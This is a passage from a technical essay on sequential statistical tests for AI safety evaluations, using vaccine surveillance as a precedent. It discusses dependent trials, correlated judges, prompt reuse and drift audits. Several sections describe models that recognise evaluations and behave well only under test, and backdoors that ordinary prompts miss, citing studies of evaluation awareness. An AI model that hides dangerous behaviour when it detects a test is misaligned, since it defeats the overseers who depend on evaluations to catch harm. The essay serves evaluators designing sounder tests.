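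Reporting delays can also invalidate the test. Suppose reports take two weeks to arrive and the developer counts every conversation without a report as harmless. At 1,000 conversations a day, the total reaches the lower boundary on the twelfth day, before any report could have arrived, so every model passes, however dangerous. The developer can avoid this by counting a conversation only after enough time has passed for a report to arrive. In Merck's trial, investigators followed each infant for 42 days after every dose.

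Some incidents never reach the developer. If users report only half of the incidents, the effect is the same as when a grader misses half of the dangerous replies, and a model at the dangerous rate passes more than 40% of the time. Merck's investigators contacted families on days 7, 14 and 42 instead of relying on parents to come forward, and they completed the follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. An AI developer could likewise review a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints.

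Publishing a running total of the evidence from reviewed conversations can reveal something about individual users. Csillag and Mesquita (2025), in *Differentially Private E-Values*, solve part of this problem by multiplying the evidence by random noise. They choose the noise so that the average of the noisy evidence under the null hypothesis stays at or below 1, which preserves the limit on false alarms. In the example here, one moderate privacy setting would lower the log-likelihood ratio by 1.3 on average, slightly less than one harmful conversation adds. A developer who publishes a separately protected figure for each week's data incurs this loss every week.

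### Vaccine surveillance and the maximised test

Vaccine regulators have faced most of these problems for two decades. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans sponsored by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), updates its vaccination and diagnosis records weekly. Its statisticians first tried Wald's test, which requires choosing a single value for the relative risk (the factor by which a vaccine multiplies the rate of an illness). Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) explain in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* that a badly chosen value can delay or prevent an alarm.

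The replacement is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues set out in full in 2011. Its null hypothesis is that the relative risk is 1, and its alternative is that the risk is higher, by any amount. At each look, the tester uses whichever relative risk above 1 fits the data best. If a vaccine that makes no difference would give μ cases and the tester observes c, the log-likelihood ratio is

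c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise. In a study of a meningococcal vaccine, Lieu and colleagues observed two cases of a blood disorder where they expected 0.73. The ratio was 0.74, well short of the critical value of 2.86.

Choosing the best-fitting risk after seeing the data breaks the rule that a bet must come before the result, so neither Wald's formulas nor Ville's inequality gives a valid threshold. Statisticians set the threshold by simulation, which requires fixing a maximum length of surveillance beforehand. Lieu and colleagues used critical values between 2.77 and 3.42.

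In vaccine safety monitoring, the alternative hypothesis is one-sided because the purpose is to catch harm, so a vaccine that seems to prevent seizures should not trigger an alarm. The test has no lower boundary because the log-likelihood ratio can't fall below zero, so it can't accumulate evidence of safety. Children also receive the vaccine with or without monitoring, so stopping the monitoring early would have little benefit and could miss a harm that appears later. The final stage of an AI release is similar, because no wider group remains to be given access.

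A developer could estimate the expected number of incidents for a new model from its predecessor's incident rate. If the old model had one incident per 10,000 conversations, the developer would expect three in 30,000. With a critical value of 3.3, which Lieu and colleagues used when surveillance was to end at five expected cases, it would take nine incidents in those 30,000 conversations to raise an alarm.

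### A signal from the vaccine records

*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* describes the test's first confirmed signal, which concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox), known as MMRV. From 2007, the Datalink compared weekly counts of six outcomes after vaccination with historical rates, using a threshold that kept the chance of a false alarm below 5% over several years. After about 43,000 doses, the test signalled an excess of seizures in children aged 12 to 23 months.

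The statisticians treated the signal as a reason to investigate. They checked medical records and compared the children with others who had received the same protection in two separate injections on the same day. The CDC reported preliminary rates of nine fever-related seizures per 10,000 vaccinations with the combined vaccine and four with separate injections. In February 2008 the government's vaccine advisers heard the findings and dropped their stated preference for the combined vaccine, though doctors could still use it.

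A larger analysis, with 83,107 children who received the combined vaccine, confirmed the result. The risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), which is 4.3 extra fever-related seizures per 10,000 doses. At that rate, about 18 children had an extra seizure before the test signaled.

The harm rate of the same vaccine also depends heavily on who receives it. *Measles-containing vaccines and febrile seizures in children age 4 to 6 years* found one fever-related seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination among 86,750 older children. At the excess rate seen in toddlers, there would have been about 37 extra seizures. The older group was safer in this case, but in a staged AI release the next group is more likely to be the riskier one.

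The test doesn't always beat simpler methods. When Lieu and colleagues applied it to past records of the rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in 1999, it raised an alarm after 16 weeks, about when doctors' voluntary reports were already drawing attention. The test is still used, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied it to monthly data.

### Records that change

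A recorded harm rate can change even when the product does not. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of Wald's test on two whooping-cough vaccines. The older vaccine should have shown more seizures than its replacement, but the records showed fewer. Recorded seizures had risen over the years, most likely because the health plans had improved their data collection, and this rise made the newer vaccine look worse. An AI developer that improves its misuse monitor between two releases would make the same mistake if it compared the releases' raw incident counts.

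Individual records change too. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example in which each illness has a one-in-three chance of falling in the weeks right after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. Four illnesses occur, all in those weeks. The probability of this under the null hypothesis is 1.2%, so the test raises an alarm. A later check shows that one of the four happened outside those weeks. The probability of at least three of the four falling in those weeks is 11.1%, more than twice the 5% false-alarm probability allowed for the whole surveillance.

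Some investigators freeze the data at each look, even after learning that a record was wrong. Others restart the test as though they had used none of their error allowance. Silva and Maro instead have the tester state in advance how many records might be wrong at each look, and choose thresholds that keep the error rate within its limit even if that many are. Surveillance must also run long enough to preserve the chance of detecting a real harm. For incident reports about AI, which investigators may take weeks to confirm or dismiss, their method is better than freezing the data, provided the developer does not guess too low a number of wrong records.

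### Comparing a certified model with its current version

Developers also change models after release. A regulator who has approved one version may want to know whether the version now in use still behaves the same way. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test for this that needs only the ability to send prompts to both versions:

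1. Send the same prompt to the certified model and the current one.
2. Score both replies for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Feed the scores to a small neural network, trained on earlier replies, that turns each score into a bet between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. Multiply the capital by 1 + (bet for the certified model's score) − (bet for the current model's score).
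5. Report a change if the capital reaches 20. Otherwise retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

If the model hasn't changed, both scores come from the same distribution, so the two bets cancel on average and the multiplier averages 1. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

Most updates change something, but a regulator may want to ignore small differences. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε, the largest average difference between the two bets that the regulator will accept, and divide each multiplier by e^ε. When the true average difference is at most ε, the divided multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1.

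The experiments used three small open models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are far weaker than current models, so the results are best read as a demonstration of the method. Fine-tuning removed each model's safety training in steps, giving ten altered versions per model. With up to 2,000 samples and the tolerance set to zero, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer samples for versions that differed more. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

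The tolerance is hard to set because it is a distance between distributions and does not translate directly into a harm rate. Richter and colleagues suggest calibrating it against a change that everyone accepts. They measured how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they altered only its sampling settings, which gave a tolerance of 0.0038. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. One of these, trained on tasks that included describing code and altering sentences, had become more toxic than a version tuned to refuse less.

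An alarm from this test means that behaviour has changed, for better or worse. In a second experiment, the test correctly flagged a model that translated much better than the original. The test can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts hardly ever set it off. As with any single e-process, the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the two versions behave alike.

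If each version is compared only with the one before it, twenty updates that each add 0.2 percentage points can raise a harm rate from 1% to 5% without any single increase looking alarming. Comparing every version with the certified one prevents this.

### A lifetime limit on bad updates

Every update is another chance to release a bad version by mistake. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI systems that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The dangerous outcome is approving a drug that is not equivalent, which the analyst may do at most 5% of the time. Updates can change error rates a great deal. In one earlier benchmark, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 inside such a system raised its error rate from 8% to 78%.

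The continual validation method freezes each proposed version and tests it on newly simulated studies whose correct answer is "not equivalent". It releases the version only if an upper confidence bound on the error rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. As with checkpoints, updates share a fixed error budget. Update r gets a share proportional to 1/r², so each update must meet the limit at a higher confidence level than the last. The chance of ever releasing a version with an error rate above 4.52% is at most 0.5%, which keeps the error rate of each later decision at or below 5%.

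At these stricter levels, the number of simulated studies that suffices for a good update grows only with the logarithm of the update's position in the sequence. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the hundredth update needs about 2.4 times as many studies as the first. Each validation uses a fixed number of studies because their confidence bounds don't allow early stopping.

In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and they repeated each run 20 times. One analyst judged drug equivalence, and the other decided whether an online shop should launch a new feature. The table shows how many runs released at least one version with an error rate above 5%.

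| Rule for releasing an update | Drug analyst | Shop analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Release if it detects more real effects | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Release if it passes a fixed benchmark | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The second rule, the usual improvement test, did worse for the shop analyst than having no rule. An analyst that approves things more readily detects more real effects, so the rule favors updates that raise the error rate. One version released under this rule had an error rate of 82%. A developer who approves model updates because users find them more helpful risks the same mistake, since a model that refuses less may also help more attackers.

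In one run, the developer model proposed checking the shop's sales data every day and launching as soon as the result looked significant, which raised the error rate to 17%. Continual validation rejected the change. The model then devised a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and tightened the final threshold to compensate. This rule had an error rate of 4.3%.

The final versions still detected 82% and 96% as many real effects as the final versions under an idealised rule that could see each version's estimated error rate. But the guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios, and it assumes that the analyst can't tell simulated studies from real ones. In scenarios outside the simulations, the drug analyst's error rate sometimes exceeded 5%, with a maximum of 5.8%. Both conditions are harder to meet when testing for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can simulate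 every kind of attack and a capable model may recognise a test.

### Improved, worsened or much the same

A developer comparing two versions of a model often needs to know whether the new one is better, worse or about the same. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a test for these three verdicts. Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score over all prompts is the change in accuracy. The new version is better if this change is above a tolerance, worse if it is below minus the tolerance, and about the same if it is in between.

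Four betting tests run on the same data. Two look for a change beyond the tolerance, one in each direction. The other two look for evidence that the change is within the tolerance, and both must succeed before the developer can call it negligible. Whatever the true change, a wrong verdict requires rejecting one of at most two true null hypotheses. Requiring each test to reach a capital of 40 instead of 20 therefore keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at or below 5%, whenever labelling stops.

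To save human labels, another language model, the judge, predicts the score of every prompt, and humans check a sample to correct its errors. The standard way to choose the sample concentrates on prompts where the judge is unsure. In simulations, this needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. When a judge is 99% sure of an answer, the standard method rarely checks it, so a mistake there has a very large weight in the estimate. Every bet has to be small so that one such mistake can't bankrupt the bettor, and evidence therefore accumulates slowly. Zhou, Xie and Liu check each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true score could fall below the prediction, and their method needed fewer labels than every other method they tried.

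To test safety, the developer could score a prompt −1 if only the new version gives a dangerous reply and +1 if only the old one does. The developer could keep the old version in place until the test reaches a verdict, and "worsened" would be a reason to withdraw the update. But the test measures the average score, which is zero if an update makes the model dangerous on 2% of prompts and safe on a different 2%. The verdict would then be "negligible", even though attackers could now do something they could not do before. The developer should therefore run separate tests for the most serious kinds of harm.

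## Where independence fails and what that does to the errors

Every design so far, from the test of a single model to a chain of updates, accumulates evidence by multiplying one factor per trial. When trials are dependent, the bounds on false alarms and missed dangers still hold if each factor accounts for the earlier results, as in the example of prompts drawn without replacement. If the evaluator instead multiplies factors computed as if the trials were independent, the product is not the true likelihood ratio, and neither bound applies.

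When trials are dependent, Wald's test is also no longer guaranteed to need the fewest trials, even if the evaluator works out the correct likelihood ratio. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem covers only independent trials with the same distribution.

### Ten runs of every prompt

Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, as it may when the evaluator turns off the randomness in its sampling. A dangerous model gives a dangerous reply to 5% of prompts, and an acceptable model to 1%. The evaluator runs each prompt ten times and counts the results as ten independent trials.

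Ten clean runs lower the log-likelihood total by 0.41, so the test reaches its lower boundary of −4.55 during the twelfth clean prompt. If a prompt works, its ten dangerous replies would add 16.1, which is enough to cross the upper boundary from anywhere in the continuation region. The test therefore raises an alarm if any of the first 12 prompts works and passes the model otherwise. Its error rates are

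missed danger: 0.95^12 = 54%

false alarm: 1 − 0.99^12 = 11%

The evaluator had set limits of 1% and 5% on the two error rates. Both rates rise because repetition exaggerates the evidence in both directions. When the test passes a model, the evaluator calculates a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, but the true ratio after 12 clean prompts is 0.61, which is very weak evidence. When the test raises an alarm, the true ratio is at most 5, because only one prompt has worked.

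A correct test counts each prompt once. A model with no dangerous replies then needs 111 prompts to pass, and the nine extra runs of each prompt add no evidence.

### Prompt families and the design effect

Replies to one prompt usually vary, and replies to different prompts can be correlated if the prompts come from one template. The standard measure of the loss is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups reduces the effective number of trials:

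design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. For a modest correlation of 0.1, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a design effect of 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25. At that correlation, a benchmark of 500 prompts, with 25 from each of 20 templates, would provide about as much information as 147 independent prompts.

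The design effect describes how much an average varies, so using it to adjust a likelihood ratio is only an approximation. The beta-binomial model is more exact because it gives each prompt its own harm rate, which varies around the model's average. With a correlation of 0.1 and an average harm rate of 5%, a prompt gives ten clean replies 70% of the time, compared with 60% if replies were independent. A dangerous model then gives 111 clean replies in a row, enough to pass a test that assumes independence, 1.9% of the time instead of 0.3%. That already exceeds the 1% limit on missed dangers, and other dangerous models pass after one or two dangerous replies.

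Real correlations can be much larger. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when the analysis accounts for repeated sampling of the same question. The design effect is a ratio of variances, so tripling the standard error gives a design effect of about nine, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.9 with ten runs per question.

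Adding variants per template helps less and less, because the effective number of trials can never exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case from a project to sort medical complaints in Kinyarwanda by urgency. A program had generated the 17,942 rows of its evaluation set from nine sentences by changing the greeting, the time expression and the closing line. If variants of the same sentence had a correlation of only 0.1, the set would be equivalent to at most 90 independent trials, too few for a clean run to pass the cyberattack test. With a correlation of 1, it would be equivalent to nine. Bayizere's own rule counts distinct sentences and gives no verdict on this set.

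*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) takes a similar approach to models that misbehave broadly after narrow training. Its main comparisons use 50 answers to each of eight questions, and its statistical tests treat the question as the unit of analysis. The measured rate of misalignment also depends heavily on which questions are chosen. In the earlier experiment that Nadaf builds on, models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

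Developers rarely publish enough to work out the correlation between trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews nine public disclosures and finds none that reports how its trials depend on one another. The nearest thing to an estimate in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is a remark that one flagged prompt had succeeded in about half of its sampled replies.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

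Evaluators often use language models as judges, and some use several in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well this works by having nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

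The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design effect formula, the nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to the correlation, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

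When all nine judges agreed, their verdict was correct 91% of the time. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, a unanimous verdict would have been correct 99.99% of the time. An evaluator who multiplied the likelihood ratios of the nine votes as if they were independent would therefore be far too confident.

Shared mistakes also make rules that require agreement less effective. Suppose two judges each flag 5% of harmless replies, and a reply counts as dangerous only if both flag it. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 0.25% of harmless replies. With a correlation of 0.39, they would both flag 2.1%. At that correlation, if both judges catch every dangerous reply, about 3.1% of an acceptable model's replies are marked dangerous, and the cyberattack test raises an alarm more often than it passes the model.

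Kohli's judges included older models such as GPT-4o, and their main task was not grading dangerous replies. A second task, choosing the better of two replies, gave about the same number of effective votes. Judges of cyberattacks might be more or less correlated, and evaluators can measure the correlation on replies that experts have already graded.

A single judge can also make many trials fail together. If there is a 10% chance that the judge can't recognise this kind of danger at all and marks every reply clean, a clean run is evidence that the judge is blind as well as that the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.23 after about 75 clean trials, then rises to 0.69 after 300, because by then even an acceptable model would probably have produced a dangerous reply that a working judge would have marked. Beyond about 75, more clean trials therefore weaken the evidence that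 the model is acceptable. Mixing a few known dangerous replies into the judge's work would quickly show whether it can recognise them.

### The same items at every checkpoint

Developers like to test successive checkpoints on the same items, because differences in the scores then can't come from differences in the questions. Chandrahas notes that some questions are harder for every model, which makes a paired comparison on shared items more powerful than a comparison on separate ones. But this shared difficulty also means that results from different checkpoints shouldn't be added up as if they were independent trials.

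Suppose an evaluator asks the same 100 prompts in the same order at each of 20 checkpoints, and the model's answers never change. An acceptable model has a 1% harm rate across all possible prompts, but there is a 7.9% chance that at least three of these 100 prompts elicit harmful answers. The log-likelihood total then rises by at least 0.83 at every checkpoint. A single increase of 0.83 is weak evidence, but the pooled test adds it again each time and raises a false alarm by the fourth checkpoint. Its false-alarm probability is therefore at least 7.9%, above the 5% target.

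Reusing prompts harms the detection of real dangers more. With 100 fresh prompts at each checkpoint, CUSUM at a threshold of 5.0 detects a rise to a 5% harm rate after about 110 trials on average. If the evaluator instead reuses the same 100 prompts, there is a 12% chance that at most two of them work on the dangerous model. In that case, CUSUM's total never exceeds 3.3, so it never triggers an alarm, however many checkpoints the evaluator tests.

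Separate tests at each checkpoint avoid one of these problems, because an error budget limits false alarms however the tests depend on each other. But if a model became dangerous early in training and the prompts happened to miss it, they will miss it again at the next checkpoint, so passing several tests in a row is little more evidence of safety than passing one.

### Training on the failures that tests found

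A developer who finds dangerous replies will normally train the model to stop giving them. If the developer then retests the model on the same prompts, the results no longer measure how often it gives dangerous replies to new prompts.

Suppose ten of 200 prompts elicit harmful responses, and training fixes only those ten. The model gives no harmful responses when retested on the same prompts, so it passes after 111 trials, even though its harm rate on new prompts is still 5%. If half of the retest prompts are new, the measured rate is about 2.5%, and the model still passes more than 40% of the time.

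Even if every test uses entirely new prompts, a dangerous model is more likely to pass if the developer can keep trying. When the test limits missed dangers to 1%, a dangerous model has up to a 1% chance of passing on each attempt. If the developer tests up to ten retrained versions, none with a lower harm rate, and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing can rise to almost 10%. The evaluator can prevent this by dividing the 1% limit among the attempts, as for false alarms across checkpoints.

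Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. Bayizere found that every row in one of his evaluation sets used a phrase that also appeared in the training data. This had been in the project's records from the start, in a field nobody had read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an example of better practice. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI amended the alignment section to explain which evaluations it had built after training and how one of the others related to that training. OpenAI also added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

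### A model that recognises the test

The most serious kind of dependence is a hidden cause that affects every trial at once. A dangerous model that recognises the evaluation could behave acceptably from the first trial to the last. Let h be the probability that a dangerous model does this. For any set of results,

probability under H1 ≥ h × probability under H0

because in a share h of cases the dangerous model produces results exactly as an acceptable one would. Dividing both sides by the probability under H0 shows that the likelihood ratio can never fall below h. For n clean trials in the cyberattack example it is

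h + (1 − h) × (0.95/0.99)^n

The lower boundary is 0.0105. If h is 5%, the ratio after 111 clean trials is 0.06, but an evaluator who ignores test recognition calculates 0.01 and passes the model. No number of clean trials can bring the correct ratio down to the boundary, and an evaluator who starts at even odds can't bring the probability of danger below 4.8%. An evaluator who uses the ordinary test anyway passes a dangerous model about 5.8% of the time, nearly six times the limit.

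If h is 0.5%, the test can still reach the boundary, but a clean run has to last 126 trials instead of 111. A test can therefore tolerate a value of h well below its lower boundary, but it can't make up for a larger one by running longer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reaches the same conclusion from information theory. If the model adopts one strategy when it recognises a test, and that strategy determines all its answers, all the tests together can provide no more information about the danger than the strategy does.

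The effect is milder if the model recognises only some prompts, independently each time. A dangerous model that recognises half the tests and behaves well on those shows a harm rate of 2.5% instead of 5%. More trials help in that case, provided the evaluator lowers the dangerous rate p1 to match.

The size of h for current models is unknown. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models it examined could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use well above chance, and that in each commercial family, the newest model did best. Models' written comments about being tested understate this ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions.

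Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning showed suspicion of a test, though suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes an informal experiment in which one recent model took forbidden shortcuts much less often when told that the task was a benchmark, while its predecessor's behaviour barely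 changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reports that effects in earlier experiments vary in size and direction from model to model.

These figures describe how often models notice tests, or how an average rate changes, so they don't estimate h, which concerns a dangerous model that behaves well throughout. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports how common the awareness is but offers little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

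An evaluator could estimate h by building models known to be dangerous and checking whether any of them hide the danger. But to show with 95% confidence that h is below 1%, the evaluator would need to test 299 such models and find that none of them hid it. The models would also have to be independent, and models that one team trains with one recipe are not. So for most dangerous capabilities, an evaluator can't rule out a value of h that makes the lower boundary unreachable, and has to find other evidence before passing the model.

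### A monitor that always fired

Dependence can also make a method with a sound proof fail. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) studied a betting monitor of the kind Ville's inequality covers. The monitor watched a program that corrected forecasts, including those of weather, road traffic and electricity use. Each new forecast error received a score, which the monitor compared with the previous 250. It bet that new errors would be unusually large and raised an alarm when its capital reached 20.

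Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm probability to 5% if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. On artificial scores that met this condition, the monitor fired in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real data streams, with no errors added, it fired in all 135, when exchangeable scores would have produced at most about seven alarms on average.

The 135 runs are weaker evidence than they look because they are not independent. They came from five data streams, which Han and Qu reused with different forecasting models, random seeds and versions of the monitor. Real weather and traffic also change over time, so some of the alarms may have been correct. Han and Qu then fed the complete system artificial data with no change in it, and the monitor fired in all 60 runs, always within the first 67 steps. The system's scores therefore broke the condition even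 when nothing in the data changed, though the experiment does not show which part of the system was responsible.

Steps in the real streams were dependent partly because their data overlapped. Each step revealed the next 96 values, so it shared 95 values with the step before. An AI developer would create the same kind of overlap by scoring a long conversation after every message and counting each score as a new trial.

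Raising the threshold did not help. Han and Qu replayed the results through two other detectors, including a version of CUSUM, with thresholds from 1,000 to 100,000, and both still raised alarms in every run. The alarms also did damage, because each one made the program adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the forecast error 12 times as large as without the monitor. A developer who retrains a deployed model after every alarm runs a similar risk, since the retraining changes the data the monitor receives next.

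### One contribution per group

The safest remedy is to use each group of related trials only once. If the evaluator has ten rewordings of each attack, one reply to a randomly chosen rewording is a valid trial. Alternatively, the evaluator can count a group as dangerous if any reply in it is dangerous, and set p0 and p1 as rates per group.

The evidence lost by discarding replies depends on how strongly they are correlated. Discarding nine of ten replies loses nothing if they are identical, but loses most of the evidence if they are nearly independent. This loss may be serious when prompts are much harder to produce than replies.

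The evaluator also has to know which trials belong in the same group. Two templates may look unrelated but rely on the same trick, such as asking the model to play a character. An evaluator who is unsure can group trials more coarsely, by attack technique instead of by template, though few evaluations have 111 distinct techniques.

### Modelling the correlation

The evaluator can instead keep every reply and compute the true likelihood ratio from a model of the dependence. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, the first dangerous reply to a prompt multiplies the ratio by 5, as usual. A second dangerous reply to the same prompt multiplies it by only 1.33, because a prompt that has drawn one dangerous reply has about an 11% chance of drawing another from an acceptable model and a 14.5% chance from a dangerous one.

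The table compares this model with plain multiplication and with averaging, the next remedy. Each entry is the factor by which ten runs of one prompt change the likelihood ratio in the cyberattack example.

| Result of ten runs | Multiplying as if independent | Beta-binomial, correlation 0.1 | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| all clean | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| three dangerous | 94 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| all dangerous | 9.8 million | 12 | 5 |

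The error bounds hold only if the evaluator has the correlation right, and overestimating it can invalidate them. Suppose the evaluator runs each prompt twice and assumes a correlation of 0.9 when the replies are independent. On an acceptable model, each prompt then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.03 on average instead of 1, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds. The correlation is also hard to estimate when dangerous replies are rare. A run with no dangerous replies, which is the result that matters most for a release, contains almost no information about the correlation, so the estimate has to come from other models.

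Correlation can reduce the number of observations a test needs if the evaluator models it correctly. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures for Correlated Normal* (2023) concerns tests for finding which of several streams of normally distributed data contain a signal. When the streams share a known correlation, the best test needs fewer observations on average as that correlation rises, because shared noise is easier than independent noise to tell apart from a signal in one stream. An evaluator could benefit in the same way by comparing several models on the same prompts.

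### What remains of the optimality result

Even with the correct likelihood ratio, stopping at two fixed boundaries may no longer be the best rule. For independent trials, the best decision depends only on the current probability of danger, because future trials have the same distribution as earlier ones. With prompt families, it also depends on which prompts remain. Another run of a prompt that has already worked adds little evidence, so it may be better to stop if only such runs are left but continue if a new prompt comes next.

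Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, describe how far the theorem can be rescued. Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 that Wald's test is still nearly optimal for dependent observations when both error limits are very small. His result requires that the log-likelihood total, divided by the number of trials, settles down to a fixed positive value under H1 and a fixed negative value under H0. If I1 and I0 are the sizes of these two values, the expected number of trials is approximately

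ln(1/beta)/I0 under H0, and ln(1/alpha)/I1 under H1

and no other test with the same error limits can do better by more than a vanishing fraction. The average must also settle quickly enough. If it settles too slowly, the expected number of trials can be infinite even though every run ends. Tartakovsky (2024), in *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, extends the result to more than two hypotheses and to hypotheses that cover a range of values.

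If every prompt is run ten times with identical results, the log-likelihood ratio changes on average by a tenth as much per run, so the correct test takes about ten times as many runs. Lai's result implies that no other stopping rule could do much better with runs in that order. But the result holds only as the error probabilities approach zero, so with error limits of 5% and 1%, another rule might save a noticeable number of runs.

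The result doesn't apply to a model that may hide throughout the test. The log-likelihood total can't fall below ln h, so on an acceptable model its average change per trial approaches zero instead of a negative value.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

Averaging e-values requires no model of how they depend on each other. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, such as the likelihood ratio from one trial. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, point out that the average of e-values is an e-value even if they are dependent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Multiplying e-values is valid only if they are independent or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones.

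Vovk and Wang also prove that the evaluator can't do much better than the plain average without knowing something about the dependence. Whenever another valid rule that treats all the e-values alike gives a result above 1, the plain average is at least as large.

An evaluator can average the ratios within each prompt and then multiply the averages across independent prompts. Ten identical dangerous replies to one prompt then multiply the evidence by 5, which is correct, and ten clean replies multiply it by 0.96. To pass a model, the evaluator averages the inverse ratios instead. A model that gives no dangerous replies then needs 112 prompts to pass, however many times the evaluator runs each one. An evaluator who hopes to pass a model is therefore better off running many prompts once each.

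Averaging is also useful when separate teams test the same model on overlapping sets of prompts. Suppose three teams report e-values of 24, 9 and 3. Their product is 648, which looks overwhelming, but their average is 12, below the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level. The first team would have raised the alarm alone, so averaging can weaken strong evidence. The teams can reduce this loss by agreeing beforehand to give more weight to the test they expect to be most informative. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that ordinary p-values, by contrast, are difficult to combine under arbitrary dependence.

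### Fresh items

New prompts remove the dependence that comes from reuse and from training on failures, but someone has to write them. Bayizere's program could generate 7,700 rows per second, while each new sentence needed a person who spoke the language and knew how patients describe their symptoms. Similarly, a language model can reword a cyberattack endlessly, but the rewordings will still belong to one family of attacks.

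Recent use can be an easier source of new items. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and simulates how the new model would handle them. These items are hard to distinguish from real use, so the method may also reduce h. But ordinary users seldom attempt serious attacks, so the evaluator would still have to write most of the prompts for rare dangers. Several conversations from one user also form a group.

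### Calibration on acceptable systems

An evaluator who can't describe the dependence can still measure its effect on the error rates. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) gives a precedent from control engineering, where alarms are used to detect tampering with a system's sensors. Engineers usually calculated the false-alarm rate by assuming independent measurement errors, and simulations consistently disagreed with the result. The solution was to simulate the system in normal operation for a long time, count the false alarms at many thresholds, and choose the threshold that gave the desired rate.

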